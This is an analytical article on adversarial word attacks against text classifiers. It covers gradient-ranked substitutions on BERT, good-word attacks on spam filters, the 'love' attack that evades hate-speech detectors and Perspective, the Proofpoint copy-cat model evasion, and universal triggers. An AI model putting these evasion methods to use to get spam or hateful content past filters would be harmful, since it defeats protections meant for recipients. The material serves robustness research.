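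When the classifier is 99% confident, the factor 1 − p is 0.01. This makes the gradient tiny, so even a word with a large effect on the scores will seem to make little difference.

The table compares two possible replacements in the same sentence, assuming that d really does respond in a straight line.

| | Replacement A | Replacement B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct label with the mask | 0.99 | 0.70 |
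| d with the mask | 4.6 | 0.85 |
| Change in d when the new word goes in | −6 | −0.5 |
| Probability estimated from u | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Actual probability | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Does the label flip? | yes | no |

EUBA would check B before A, although only A flips the label. If there are enough candidates like B, phase 1 will end before it gets to A. The problem comes from combining all positions in one list. Within a single position, the ranking would still be correct in this idealized case, since every word there has the same starting probability. Sorting by the estimated d instead would put A first, at −1.4 against 0.35 for B, but neither variant that Xu and colleagues tested does this.

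In a real classifier, the scores don't follow a straight line either. A gradient is only reliable for small changes, but replacing a word means jumping all the way from one embedding to another. BERT's twelve layers can respond to that jump in ways that the slope at the starting point doesn't predict. A word may therefore look harmless near the mask but flip the label, or look promising but fail to flip it. Checking the words that fail only makes EUBA take longer, but it may never check the ones that wrongly look harmless.

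The stopping rule then determines how many of these flips are missed. Suppose one in every 1,000 of the remaining candidates, scattered at random, would flip the label. About 60% of the time, the next 512 checks would all fail and phase 1 would end. In a 32-word review with some 600,000 candidates left, about 600 successful edits would then go unchecked. Phase 2 can recover some of the words involved, but it tries each word only in the position u selects, so it misses the flip if that position is wrong.

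Retraining may make the problem worse. Xu and colleagues retrained classifiers partly on replacements chosen by gradient, which should make the classifiers more resistant to the edits that a gradient ranks highest. Any remaining flips could then be further down EUBA's list, and some of the apparent gain in ρ could come from a less effective search. An exhaustive count on even one retrained classifier would show how large this effect is, but Xu and colleagues report only two exhaustive counts, both for classifiers trained in the ordinary way.

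## How are powerful words found when the model's internals are hidden?

EUBA's gradient estimates require white-box access. Someone who can only submit texts and read the results has to rank words in other ways. Spammers had a commercial reason to do this long before BERT existed.

### Good words in spam filters

A typical spam filter of the early 2000s gave each word a fixed weight. In a naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind, the weight was

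weight(w) = log(share of spam containing w ÷ share of legitimate email containing w)

A word found in 1% of spam and 4% of legitimate email has a weight of log 0.25, or about −1.4. The filter added up the weights of the words in a message and blocked it if the total passed a threshold. In a good-word attack, a spammer adds negatively weighted words until the total drops below the threshold, leaving the advertisement readable to a human.

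In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words this takes. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. Both filters add up one weight per word, but maximum entropy training adjusts all the weights together to fit the labels. With both thresholds set to block 10% of legitimate email, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

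Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights to make the two filters comparable, so that adding words whose weights totalled −1 would get half of the blocked spam through. The most negative weight was −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter and −0.13 in naive Bayes. Therefore, no single word could get the median blocked message through either filter, although one word could flip a message only just over the threshold.

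That limit assumes the filter counts each word once per message. If it counts every repetition, a word with a weight of −0.1 contributes −1 when it appears ten times. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) demonstrates how a spammer could get messages delivered by exploiting this in POPFile, a filter that counted every repetition.

### Working from the boundary

Lowd and Meek assumed that the attacker learns only whether the filter blocks a test message. Adding a good word to blatant spam then reveals little, because the filter will block the message either way. The attacker first needs a message close to the threshold.

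The procedure starts with one legitimate message and one spam message. The attacker turns the first into the second a word at a time, removing words that aren't in the spam and then adding words that are, until the filter blocks the result. Suppose a filter blocks totals above 3:

| Change | Words in the message | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | meeting, agenda | −3.5 | delivered |
| remove "meeting" | agenda | −1 | delivered |
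| remove "agenda" | none | 0 | delivered |
| add "pills" | pills | 2.5 | delivered |
| add "offer" | pills, offer | 3.5 | blocked |

The last two versions differ by one word and fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The blocked version is 0.5 over, so adding any word with a weight of −0.5 or lower will get it delivered.

Lowd and Meek's simpler strategy, First-N, adds each dictionary word on its own to the barely blocked message and keeps the first N words that get it delivered. In this example, it would keep both "meeting" (−2.5) and "agenda" (−1) without showing which is stronger.

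Best-N separates stronger words from weaker ones by adding a spammy word to the message as a handicap. If "cheap" has a weight of 1.5, adding it raises the message's total to 5. Adding "meeting" then lowers the total to 2.5 and the message gets through, but adding "agenda" instead lowers it only to 4. Repeating the test with different handicaps narrows the list to the strongest words.

The table shows how many words had to be added to get half of the blocked spam through, and the average number of queries needed to find them.

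| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public word counts | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First-N | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best-N | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Best-N needed roughly half as many words as First-N but took 16 to 20 times as many queries. Whether the extra queries are worthwhile depends on the size of the campaign. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test emails reasonable for delivering ten million, but thought that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

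The more accurate filter was also easier to beat with queries, because it had more words with large weights. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with a stronger penalty on large weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

First-N in effect computes one row of a flip matrix, by inserting words instead of replacing them, for a message chosen because it flips easily. One row is enough because the classifier it attacks gives a word the same weight in every message. In BERT, a word's effect depends on the words around it, so a list found on one borderline sentence might fail on the next, and a reliable ranking requires testing words in many sentences.

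Lowd and Meek found only one effective defence, frequent retraining. With a list of 1,000 good words and up to 100 additions per message, the Best-N attack made the naive Bayes filter block 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter more than 99% less. After retraining on attacked messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. But the test seems to have reused the original word lists. The defence works only if the filter's owner can retrain faster than spammers can find new good words, which Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" is the case.

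### The fewest changes for one message

A spammer may also want to get one particular message past the filter with as few changes as possible. Lowd and Meek studied this problem in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), counting each word added or disguised as one change. They proved that, for a filter with one weight per word, even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A word with a tiny weight matters only if some combination of other words brings the total within that weight of the threshold, and there are too many combinations to check.

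Finding a nearly optimal set of changes is much easier. The algorithm starts with a legitimate message and treats its differences from the spam as a list of changes. It undoes every change that isn't needed to get the message past the filter, then looks for pairs of changes that a single other change could replace. When no such replacement is left, the list is at most twice as long as the shortest possible one.

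In practice it did better than that. Over 1,000 runs per filter with a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median was 10 changes for maximum entropy and 23 for naive Bayes. More than half of the results were within 17% of the optimum, and the worst was 50% above it. The median number of queries was high, at 119,000 and 261,000 respectively. Limiting the attacker to 1,000 randomly chosen words cut this to about 9,000 and 23,000, while the number of changes rose only to 12 and 31, so useful words must have been plentiful. These medians exclude runs that never found a starting pair near the boundary, which made up 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs across the different word lists.

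### "Love" and hate-speech detectors

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) applied good-word attacks to hate-speech detection in *All You Need is "Love"*. They rebuilt seven classifiers from earlier papers, five that used words and two that used short strings of characters, and edited hateful posts in ways that people could still understand.

One edit added 10 to 50 harmless words to the end of each post. The researchers measured the effect with F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of hateful posts caught with the share of flagged posts that were hateful. Common English words lowered F1 from 0.70 to 0.27 for one word-based neural network. Common words from the non-hateful part of its own training data lowered it to 0.15. For the two character-based classifiers, F1 fell from 0.75 to between 0.47 and 0.50 with either word list.

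Gröndahl and colleagues explain this by an asymmetry between the labels. Adding an insult can make a friendly post hateful, but a hateful post stays hateful when friendly words are added. An ordinary classifier combines the evidence from all the words, so enough harmless words can outweigh the insult.

Their best-known attack removed all the spaces from a post and added the single word "love". It reduced the F1 of all five word-based classifiers to 0.01 or less, but removing the spaces was enough to do this, because a word-based classifier then treats the whole post as one unknown word. For the character-based classifiers, removing the spaces lowered F1 to 0.54 and 0.56, and adding "love" lowered it only slightly more, to 0.52 and 0.55. The title therefore overstates the word's effect. The researchers also chose "love" by intuition, without ranking any candidates, so a stronger word may have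 existed.

The same attack worked on Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity. The scores of nine insulting sentences fell from between 0.88 and 0.99 to between 0.15 and 0.37, below 0.40, the upper limit for "unlikely to be considered toxic". Gröndahl and colleagues didn't test Perspective by removing the spaces without adding "love", so it is unknown how much the word contributed to the drop.

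A single word did have a clear effect in the opposite direction, raising the toxicity scores of harmless sentences. Adding a curse word raised the score of "You are great" from 0.03 to 0.82 and that of "Food is amazing" from 0.02 to 0.68. The scores of two other harmless sentences rose similarly. Four hand-picked examples can't establish how often this happens, but they show that a single word could outweigh an otherwise friendly sentence in a widely used product.

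Such findings go out of date quickly. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues used typos, extra spaces and punctuation to lower Perspective's scores for the same nine insults to between 0.02 and 0.20. When Gröndahl and colleagues repeated those edits, the scores were between 0.38 and 0.94, which they took as a sign that Google had updated the service. The seven classifiers that Gröndahl and colleagues attacked also predate BERT.

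### Deleting words one at a time

If the classifier returns probabilities as well as a label, the attacker no longer has to start near the decision boundary, because every query shows how far an edit has moved the prediction. TextFooler, for example, deletes each word of a text in turn and ranks the words by how far the label's probability falls.

Suppose a classifier labels the headline "Chipmaker shares fall after warning" as business news with a probability of 0.90.

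| Word deleted | Probability of "business" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| shares | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| fall | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| warning | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| after | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Chipmaker | 0.96 | −0.06 |

If deleting a word changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score, which puts such words at the top of the list. A word whose deletion lowered "business" from 0.90 to 0.40 and raised "technology" from 0.06 to 0.50 would score 0.50 + 0.44 = 0.94.

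TextBugger, an attack that Li, Ji and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds a step for longer documents. It first runs the classifier on each sentence separately, keeps the sentences that receive the same label as the whole document, and sorts them by the classifier's confidence. It then scores the words in those sentences by deletion. Finally, it misspells the chosen words or replaces them with words that have similar embeddings.

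Deletion takes one query per word, plus one for the original text. A 43-word news story takes 44 queries, compared with 860,000 for the exhaustive search of Xu and colleagues. Choosing replacements for the same story could take TextFooler up to 2,150 more queries, at 50 synonyms per word, if no replacement worked.

The ranking takes little work because it covers only the words already in the text, so it can't show whether "Linux" or "striker" would be the better replacement for "shares". A negative score offers a weak hint. "Chipmaker" has a negative score because it pushes the headline away from "business", probably towards "technology", so it might help to flip other business stories. An attacker could collect such words from many texts, but would miss any word that rarely appears outside the category it suggests, and would still have to test each collected word in new sentences.

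Deleting one word at a time can also miss words that together support the same label. Suppose a review has three damning adjectives, each adding 3 points to a lead of 9 for "negative" over "positive". With only these two labels, "negative" has a probability of 99.99%. Deleting any one adjective reduces the lead to 6 and the probability to 99.75%. Each adjective would therefore get an importance of about 0.002, although together they determine the label.

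### Ranking words on a copy

Another option is to train a substitute model to imitate the hidden one, using texts paired with the hidden model's outputs, and then rank words on the substitute. The attacker can inspect the substitute fully, so any ranking method works, including those that use gradients, and the attacker doesn't need to query the real system again until the final test. That test matters because two models can agree on most labels and still respond differently to the same word, as Wallace and colleagues' classifiers did to "nothing".

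Lowd and Meek used public word counts as a crude substitute of this kind in their spam experiments. They ranked words by how much more often each appeared in ordinary English text than in a public archive of spam, which is close to how naive Bayes sets its weights. The number of words needed depended heavily on both the source of the English text and the filter. With counts from Reuters news articles, 112 words got half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, but the maximum entropy filter required 735. With counts from USENET, a network of discussion groups, maximum entropy required fewer words than naive Bayes, 149 compared with 257. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers were already padding their emails with them.

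In September 2019, security researchers Pearce and Landers presented an attack of this type on Proofpoint's commercial email filter. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes its code as stealing scored datasets to create "a copy-cat model". The filter wrote its scores into email headers, where the researchers could read them. According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces a case study from the security organization MITRE, they trained a small neural network to predict one of these scores. The score ran from 1 to 999, with higher values meaning safer. The network's input was a bag of words, which records the words an email contains but not their order. Pearce and Landers then searched the copy for words that raised or lowered the score and used them to write emails that got past the live filter.

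This is the final test a substitute model needs, but neither PromptRiskDB nor the shorter summary by AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, gives a success rate or the number of words each email needed, so the case shows that some of the ranking carried over, but not how much.

Proofpoint disputed the importance of the finding after the flaw entered the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities as CVE-2019-20634. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the company rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. It said that the copied score was an intermediate value that the product did not use directly to block spam, that most customers also ran a second engine that adapted to each recipient, and that it updated its spam rules every five minutes. These are the vendor's claims about its own product, though frequent updates are a defence that Lowd and Meek had recommended. Proofpoint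 also advised customers to stop their servers from returning scored emails to senders who had written to non-existent addresses, and let them remove the score headers altogether. Without those scores, an attacker would have much less data for training a copy.

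## How large a share of the reversals do a few words account for?

Xu and colleagues tried every word in every position for BERT on AG and MR, which gave them an exact κ for each word. Nearly every word had some power to flip decisions, and a few had several times the average.

| | AG | MR |
|---|---|---|
| κ that 95% of words reach or exceed | 6.5% | 12.4% |
| Average κ | 9.1% | 16.2% |
| κ given for the top 0.1% of words | 38.7% | 49.4% |

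According to Chandler, one-tenth of 1% of the 30,000 words in the vocabulary could account for almost half of all the reversals "in some specific applications". Whether that is true depends on what "account for" means, because the same experiments give a share below 1% under one meaning and above 90% under another.

### A few strong words on a broad base

Most flips come from a modest ability to flip decisions that almost every word has. The middle row of the table is closer to the top row than to the bottom one. Suppose we capped every AG word's κ at 6.5% and set κ to zero for the weakest 5% of words. The average κ would still be 0.95 × 6.5% = 6.2%, about two thirds of the real average. The same calculation for MR gives 11.8%, nearly three quarters of the real average of 16.2%.

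Fragile sentences may partly explain why many words can flip decisions, but the published figures don't show whether most words flip the same sentences. The amount of overlap strongly affects how large a share of the reversals a short list can account for.

The figure for the strongest 0.1% of words is about four times the average on AG and three times the average on MR. That group contains 20 words if the percentage refers to the 20,000 whole words that Xu and colleagues normally test, or 30 if it refers to the full vocabulary.

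### What 38.7% and 49.4% measure

Xu and colleagues introduce the two figures for the strongest words with the phrase "as much as". This sounds like a maximum, but on AG it can't be one, because the first version of the paper, also by Xu and colleagues, gives "Linux" alone a κ of 49%. Nor can 38.7% be the share of stories that the top words flip between them, since "Linux" would exceed that without any help. (Both points assume that the two figures come from similar samples of stories.)

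The percentages are most likely thresholds, meaning that each word in the top 0.1% flips at least 38.7% of the AG stories or 49.4% of the MR reviews. Xu and colleagues use this kind of threshold for the 95% of words in the same sentence. The percentages could also be averages over the top group.

Chandler's "almost half" is probably the 49.4% from film reviews, the closest figure in the κ results for the top 0.1%. It would be more exact to say that each of some 20 words can flip almost half of the film reviews. The 49.4% isn't a share of all reversals, because a review counts towards the κ of every word that can flip it. If 20 words each flip 49.4% of the reviews, the average review is flipped by about ten of them.

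### A share of every successful pair

Taken literally, "all reversals" would mean every pair of a sentence and a word that can flip it, each marked by a 1 in the flip matrix. Neither Chandler nor Xu and colleagues calculate the top words' share of these pairs, but the published averages are enough to calculate an upper bound.

For 1,000 correctly classified AG stories and 20,000 words, the matrix has 20 million cells, and an average κ of 9.1% means that 1.82 million of them contain a 1. Each word can contribute at most 1,000 of these, so the top 20 words can contribute at most 20,000, or 1.1% of the total. On MR, where 3.24 million cells contain a 1, the maximum is 0.6%. The top 20 words would reach these maximums only if each one flipped every sentence. If each had a κ of 38.7% on AG and 49.4% on MR, their combined shares would be about 0.4% and 0.3%.

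A list of words that accounted for half of the 1s would be very long. On AG, the words left off the list could account for no more than the other 910,000. At least 95% of words flip 65 or more of the 1,000 stories, so 14,000 of these words account for at least 910,000. The 1,000 weakest words might flip nothing, so they could be left off too, for a total of at most 15,000. The list must therefore contain at least 5,000 words, a quarter of the vocabulary. For MR, the same argument gives about 5,900.

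The claim is therefore wrong by a factor of 50 or more if it is read as a statement about successful pairs. Removing the influence of the top 20 words would leave over 98% of those pairs in place, which matters to anyone who wants a classifier to be robust to every possible substitution.

Chandler's phrase could also refer to the one-word edits that TextFooler, BAE and CLARE happened to find. Xu and colleagues noticed that many of these used the same words, but they don't report how many used words from the top 0.1%.

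### Sentences that a short list can flip

An attacker needs only one word that works to change the label of a particular sentence. The useful measure of a word list is therefore its coverage, the share of sentences whose label at least one word on it can flip.

The best evidence comes from SP-Attack, which tries the 50 words with the highest estimated κ. These are 0.25% of the 20,000 words tested, or 0.17% of the full vocabulary. Among test sentences that BERT had classified correctly, Xu and colleagues report that the attack flipped 82.7% for AG and 93.5% for MR. These rates count only flips that passed the similarity check, so the 50 words would flip at least as many sentences without it.

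Results for the other classifiers were broadly similar. Success rates for BERT, distilBERT and RoBERTa on the four datasets ranged from 68.1% (RoBERTa on SST2) to 94.2% (distilBERT on HATE).

The figures for 50 words also set a minimum for the 30 words in Chandler's one-tenth of 1%. If 30 of the 50 are picked at random, each word has a 60% chance of being included, so any sentence that the full list can flip has at least a 60% chance of being flipped by one of the 30. Random sets of 30 therefore keep at least 60% of the coverage on average, and the best set must do at least that well. This minimum is 49.6% on AG and 56.1% on MR, so "almost half" is roughly the worst possible coverage for the best 30 words on AG. The real figure is probably much higher, because coverage can be as low as the minimum only if each sentence flips for just one of the 50 words.

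High coverage doesn't prove that the words on the list are unusual, however. An average word flips 9.1% of the AG stories. If 50 randomly chosen words flipped stories independently of one another, together they would cover

1 − (1 − 0.091)⁵⁰ ≈ 99%

If instead they all flipped the same stories, they would cover only about 9%. The figure for random words must be somewhere in between, but Xu and colleagues don't report a run of SP-Attack with 50 random words. The 82.7% result shows that a short list is enough to attack most stories, but without that comparison we can't tell how much the ranking by κ contributed.

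### Why the two strongest words may not be the best pair

SP-Attack chooses words by their individual κ and ignores overlap, so it can choose words that flip the same texts. In the earlier toy matrix, "Linux" flips the three business stories, "software" flips two of them, and "striker" flips only the technology story.

| List | Sum of the two κ values | Stories flipped | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
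| Linux, software | 75% + 50% = 125% | s1, s2, s3 | 75% |
| Linux, striker | 75% + 25% = 100% | s1, s2, s3, s4 | 100% |

"Software" has twice the κ of "striker" but adds nothing once "Linux" is on the list.

Words that push towards the same label are especially likely to overlap. If half of a set of film reviews are positive, a word that only turns positive reviews negative can have a κ of at most 50%, and a list of 1,000 such words cannot cover more than 50% either. On MR, most of the ten highest-κ words are negative, such as "never". SP-Attack could not have reached 93.5% on a balanced set if its 50 words worked in only one direction, so many of its successes must have turned negative reviews positive. Positive words further down the list could have done this, or the loss of the word that each edit replaced, as when "table" replaced "slow" in the simple classifier described earlier.

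### Greedy selection

Finding the list of a given length that covers the most sentences is called the maximum coverage problem. Trying every list is hopeless, since there are about 10¹⁵⁰ ways to choose 50 words from 20,000. The usual shortcut is a greedy algorithm:

1. Choose the word that flips the most sentences.
2. Set aside the sentences it flips.
3. Choose the word that flips the most of the remaining sentences, and repeat until the list is full.

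In the toy matrix, the algorithm chooses "Linux" and sets aside s1, s2 and s3. Only s4 remains, so it chooses "striker" next.

Greedy selection doesn't always find the best list. Suppose word A flips sentences 1, 2, 4 and 5, word B flips 1, 2 and 3, and word C flips 4, 5 and 6. The best two-word list is B and C, which together flip all six sentences. The greedy algorithm picks A first because it flips the most sentences, and then B or C adds only one more, for a total of five.

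There is a limit to how badly it can do. Let C be the coverage of the best possible list of k words, and let c be what the greedy algorithm has covered so far. The words on the best list must cover at least C − c of what is still missing. There are k of them, so at least one would add (C − c)/k or more. The greedy algorithm always takes the word that adds the most, so each step closes at least 1/k of the gap. After k steps,

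remaining gap ≤ (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × C

For two words, the gap is at most 25% of C. For 50 words, it is at most 36.4%, and for a list of any length it stays below 1/e, about 36.8%. The greedy list therefore achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

Ranking by κ alone has a far weaker guarantee. The single strongest word must cover at least 1/k of what the best list covers, but the other words may flip only the sentences it already flips. A list of 50 words is therefore guaranteed only 2% of the best coverage. SP-Attack did much better in the experiments, succeeding on 82.7% of the AG stories and 93.5% of the MR reviews, so a better choice of words could add at most 17.3 and 6.5 percentage points. The greater benefit might be a shorter list with the same coverage, which would require fewer queries per sentence.

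Greedy selection needs to know which sentences each word flips, and κ alone doesn't contain this. EUBA collects this information as it runs, in a set of successful words for each sentence, but the published pseudocode keeps only the total for each word and label. Saving the sets would take little storage, since a matrix of 1,000 sentences and 20,000 words takes 2.5 megabytes at one bit per cell. The flips EUBA misses could lead greedy selection to a worse list, but they couldn't exaggerate the list's coverage of those sentences, because the classifier has confirmed every recorded flip.

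Coverage of new sentences could still be lower. By the 40th or 50th word, the algorithm may be choosing between words that each add two or three sentences not already covered, and a word chosen for adding one more sentence than another may be no better on new sentences. A fair test would be to choose the list using one set of sentences and measure its coverage on another.

### Giving one token credit for each flip

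Shares of reversals add up to 100% only if each reversal counts once. *Documentation vs. Code Patterns* (Hossain, Dwyer and Tasnim, 2026) counts them this way in a study of models that help write test oracles, the parts of software tests that state the correct outcome. The models take test code, the method it tests and the accompanying documentation, and predict whether the test should expect an exception (a program's signal that something has gone wrong) or check an ordinary result.

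One of the models, TOGLL, has 110 million parameters, about as many as BERT-base. On automatically generated tests from 25 Java systems, it recognized 99.98% of the cases that called for an exception. Removing the documentation clauses that state when a method throws an exception hardly affected its accuracy. Hossain and colleagues therefore looked for other parts of the input that its decisions depended on.

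They scored each token (a word, word fragment, symbol or piece of spacing) by gradient times input and ranked the tokens by the size of the score. Starting with the highest-ranked token, they replaced tokens one at a time with a neutral placeholder, keeping the earlier replacements in place, until the model no longer predicted an exception. When the prediction flipped, they credited the last token replaced. For TOGLL, they stopped after 30 replacements.

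They also tested Doc2OracLL, a model with 7 billion parameters, and repeated the experiment on tests written by developers. In the table, "Layer" is the model layer at which they calculated the scores.

| Model | Tests | Layer | Median replacements before a flip | Token with most credit | Its share of flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOGLL | generated | 6 | 4 | newline | 81.86% |
| TOGLL | generated | input | 11 | newline | 42.56% |
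| TOGLL | developer-written | 6 | 3 | newline | 81.38% |
| Doc2OracLL | generated | 16 | 198 | opening bracket | 4.00% |
| Doc2OracLL | developer-written | 16 | 199 | newline | 4.30% |

In the first row, the newline receives more than four fifths of the credit, a far greater concentration than any in the κ results. But Hossain and colleagues measured the effect of removing tokens already in the text, whereas κ measures the effect of putting in a new word. Their result is closer to what TextFooler's deletion test measures.

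The credit is also hard to interpret because the replacements accumulate. Suppose "exception" leads the alternative by 5 points, and replacing "Throwable" reduces the lead by 3, replacing "null" by 1.5, and replacing a newline by 1. In that order, the lead falls to 2, then 0.5, then −0.5, and the newline gets all the credit for the flip, even though it had the smallest effect and replacing it alone would have left a lead of 4. Replacing the newline first and "Throwable" second would give the credit to "null" instead.

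This complication is common. The median was four replacements, so at least half of TOGLL's flips on the generated tests came after three or more other tokens had already been replaced. The first two rows of the table use the same model and tests, but calculating the scores at the input layer changes the order of replacement and cuts the newline's share almost in half. That order also flipped fewer predictions within the 30 replacements, 77.40% instead of 96.89%, so the two shares describe somewhat different sets of flips.

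Greedy selection would produce the same kind of distortion if someone read its steps as shares of responsibility. In the toy matrix, "Linux" would get credit for three stories and "software" for none, although "software" alone can flip two of them. Dividing the credit for each story equally among the words that can flip it gives shares that don't depend on the order of selection. "Linux" would then get half of the total credit, and "software" and "striker" a quarter each.

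A newline is also one of the most common tokens in source code. If newlines made up 80% of the tokens the researchers replaced, we would expect them to account for about 80% of the flips even if every token were equally likely to flip the decision. Hossain and colleagues don't report how often they replaced a newline without causing a flip, so the size of this effect is unknown. They call the token credited with a flip "a diagnostic cue rather than a complete explanation".

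The evidence that TOGLL depends heavily on a few tokens is stronger than the evidence about which token matters most. Nearly all of its correct predictions flipped within 30 replacements, and the model's normal decoding procedure confirmed 99.98% of the flips found with the layer 6 ranking. Replacing each token separately in an otherwise intact input would show how many predictions a single newline can flip.

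## Which words have the most power, and why?

Most of the words with the highest κ are ones a reader would also associate with one of the labels. Xu and colleagues examined the ten strongest words for BERT on each of two datasets. On AG, seven of the ten concern technology, including "Linux". On MR, most of the ten are negative words, such as "never".

The 1,000 strongest words also differ by task:

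| Dataset | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives | Adverbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG | 899 | 41 | 55 | 5 |
| MR | 516 | 330 | 104 | 44 |

Both classifiers use the same vocabulary, so the difference must come from the tasks and their texts. The topic of a news story depends largely on the people, companies and products in it, whereas a film review often depends on what the film does or fails to do. Nouns may also dominate the AG list because they are common in the vocabulary as a whole. Xu and colleagues don't break down all 20,000 words, which would settle this.

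"Linux" flips more than just borderline stories. AG has equal numbers of world, sports, business and technology stories. If "Linux" only pushes stories towards technology, it can flip at most the other 75%, so its κ of 49% means that it flips about two thirds of them. Even flipping every business story would account for only 25 of the 49 points, so "Linux" must also flip nearly half of the world and sports stories.

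### Taking the words out and putting them in

For each of the top ten words, Xu and colleagues drew 1,000 training sentences that contained the word and 1,000 that didn't. They deleted the word from the first group and attacked the second group by replacing one word in each sentence with that word. Before these changes, the classifier had nearly 100% accuracy on both groups because it had been trained on these sentences.

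Deleting the words barely lowered accuracy on AG. It lowered accuracy more on MR, although accuracy stayed above 70% for eight of the ten words. The attack lowered accuracy severely on both datasets.

Inserting "Linux" is enough to make the classifier label many stories as technology news, but the classifier rarely needs the word to recognize technology news. A real story about Linux usually mentions software, servers or programmers as well. These words all indicate the same label in the training data, which includes few if any football reports with one stray technical word. Xu and colleagues call the result a superficial correlation, because changing one word of a sports story to "Linux" doesn't make it technology news. They conclude that the classifiers give high-κ words too much weight.

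The AG results support that conclusion, but the test exaggerates the difference between deletion and attack. Deletion makes one fixed edit per sentence, while the attack can succeed at any position. A fairer comparison would put the word in one random position.

The MR results are harder to interpret, because the test is valid only if deleting a word leaves the correct label unchanged. Removing "never" from "a thriller that never drags" turns praise into a complaint. A classifier that then outputs "negative" is right, but the test counts this as an error. Part of the drop on MR therefore comes from the classifier using "never" sensibly, so the claim that it relies on superficial correlations is weaker for MR than for AG.

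### Searching for one word that works on every text

Measuring κ means checking words sentence by sentence. Wallace and colleagues searched directly for universal triggers, words or short phrases that push as many texts as possible towards a chosen label. If t is the trigger, x a text and ỹ the target label, the search tries to minimize

average over x of L(ỹ, f(t; x))

where f(t; x) is the classifier's output when t stands in front of x, and L is the loss, computed as if ỹ were the correct label.

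For SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, the first sentence is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. To turn entailment into contradiction, the search goes through these steps:

1. Put "the" in front of the hypothesis in a batch of entailment pairs.
2. For each pair, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of "the", then average the gradients over the batch.
3. Use the average in HotFlip's linear estimate to score every word in the vocabulary as a replacement for "the", and keep the 40 most promising.
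4. Run the classifier with each of these 40 words and keep the one with the lowest actual loss.
5. Repeat with new batches, starting from the current word.

For longer triggers, the search goes through the positions from left to right and can use beam search. Wallace and colleagues found that beam search helped little or not at all in classification but substantially in attacks on question-answering systems. Testing more candidates in step 4 made a large difference to a five-word attack on a sentiment classifier.

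Averaging favours words that have a similar effect on many texts, but it doesn't count flips. Suppose that lowering the loss by 2 is enough to flip any of three texts, and that the linear estimates are as follows:

| Word | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −9 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| B | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Word B should flip all three texts and word A only one, but A has the better average. Step 4 corrects many such cases because it uses the actual loss, which can't fall below zero, so one text can't contribute an enormous improvement.

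### The strongest single words on SNLI

Wallace and colleagues attacked ESIM and Decomposable Attention (DA), two neural networks that predate BERT, and averaged the gradients from both to find trigger words. They tested the words on a third classifier, DA-ELMo, which they had not used in the search. It has the same design as DA but uses ELMo embeddings, which change with the surrounding text. The table gives accuracy after adding some of these words, one at a time, to the start of the hypothesis.

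| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.49% | 89.46% | 90.88% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| Entailment | never | 0.50% | 1.07% | 0.15% |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |
| Neutral | none | 84.62% | 79.71% | 83.04% |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.53% | 8.45% | 13.61% |
| Neutral | sleeping | 6.06% | 15.84% | 28.86% |
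| Contradiction | none | 86.31% | 84.80% | 85.17% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.31% | 70.93% | 60.67% |
| Contradiction | inspiring | 78.00% | 65.83% | 70.56% |

Different words push pairs towards different labels. With "championship" in front, DA labelled 98.40% of the entailment pairs neutral. "Sad" and "scared" had a similar effect, at about 94% each. "Nobody" shifted 91.54% of the neutral pairs to contradiction.

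One could argue that "nobody" changes the meaning of the hypothesis. But "championship" doesn't negate anything, and it does almost as much damage.

The strongest words found also depend on what the researcher allows. In their attacks on film reviews, Wallace and colleagues banned words from a list of sentiment terms, since adding "amazing" to a negative review would arguably change its label. Under this ban, one word lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 46%, and ten words lowered it to 13%. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* describes a similar attack without the ban. These are its results for three-word triggers on positive reviews:

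| Method | Trigger | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | | 91.0% |
| Frequent words in negative reviews | bad, much, characters | 38.1% |
| Manual choice | bad bad bad | 37.8% |
| Best of a random sample | pointless sooooo lifeless | 11.3% |
| Gradient search | sucks lifeless lifeless | 8.6% |

The strongest triggers are plain insults, and the strongest words by κ on MR are also mostly negative. The most frequent words do far worse, partly because words like "characters" appear in both positive and negative reviews. Random search came close to gradient search at turning positive reviews negative, so effective triggers for this must be fairly common. It did less well at turning negative reviews positive, leaving accuracy at 20.3%, compared with 9.3% for gradient search.

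### Other models and searches without data

DA-ELMo lost an average of 90 points on entailment pairs across the top five triggers, slightly more than DA or ESIM, the two classifiers used in the search. On neutral pairs it lost 64 points, the same as DA and fewer than ESIM's 81. All three classifiers were trained on SNLI, so the results suggest that much of a word's power comes from the training data rather than the design of one network.

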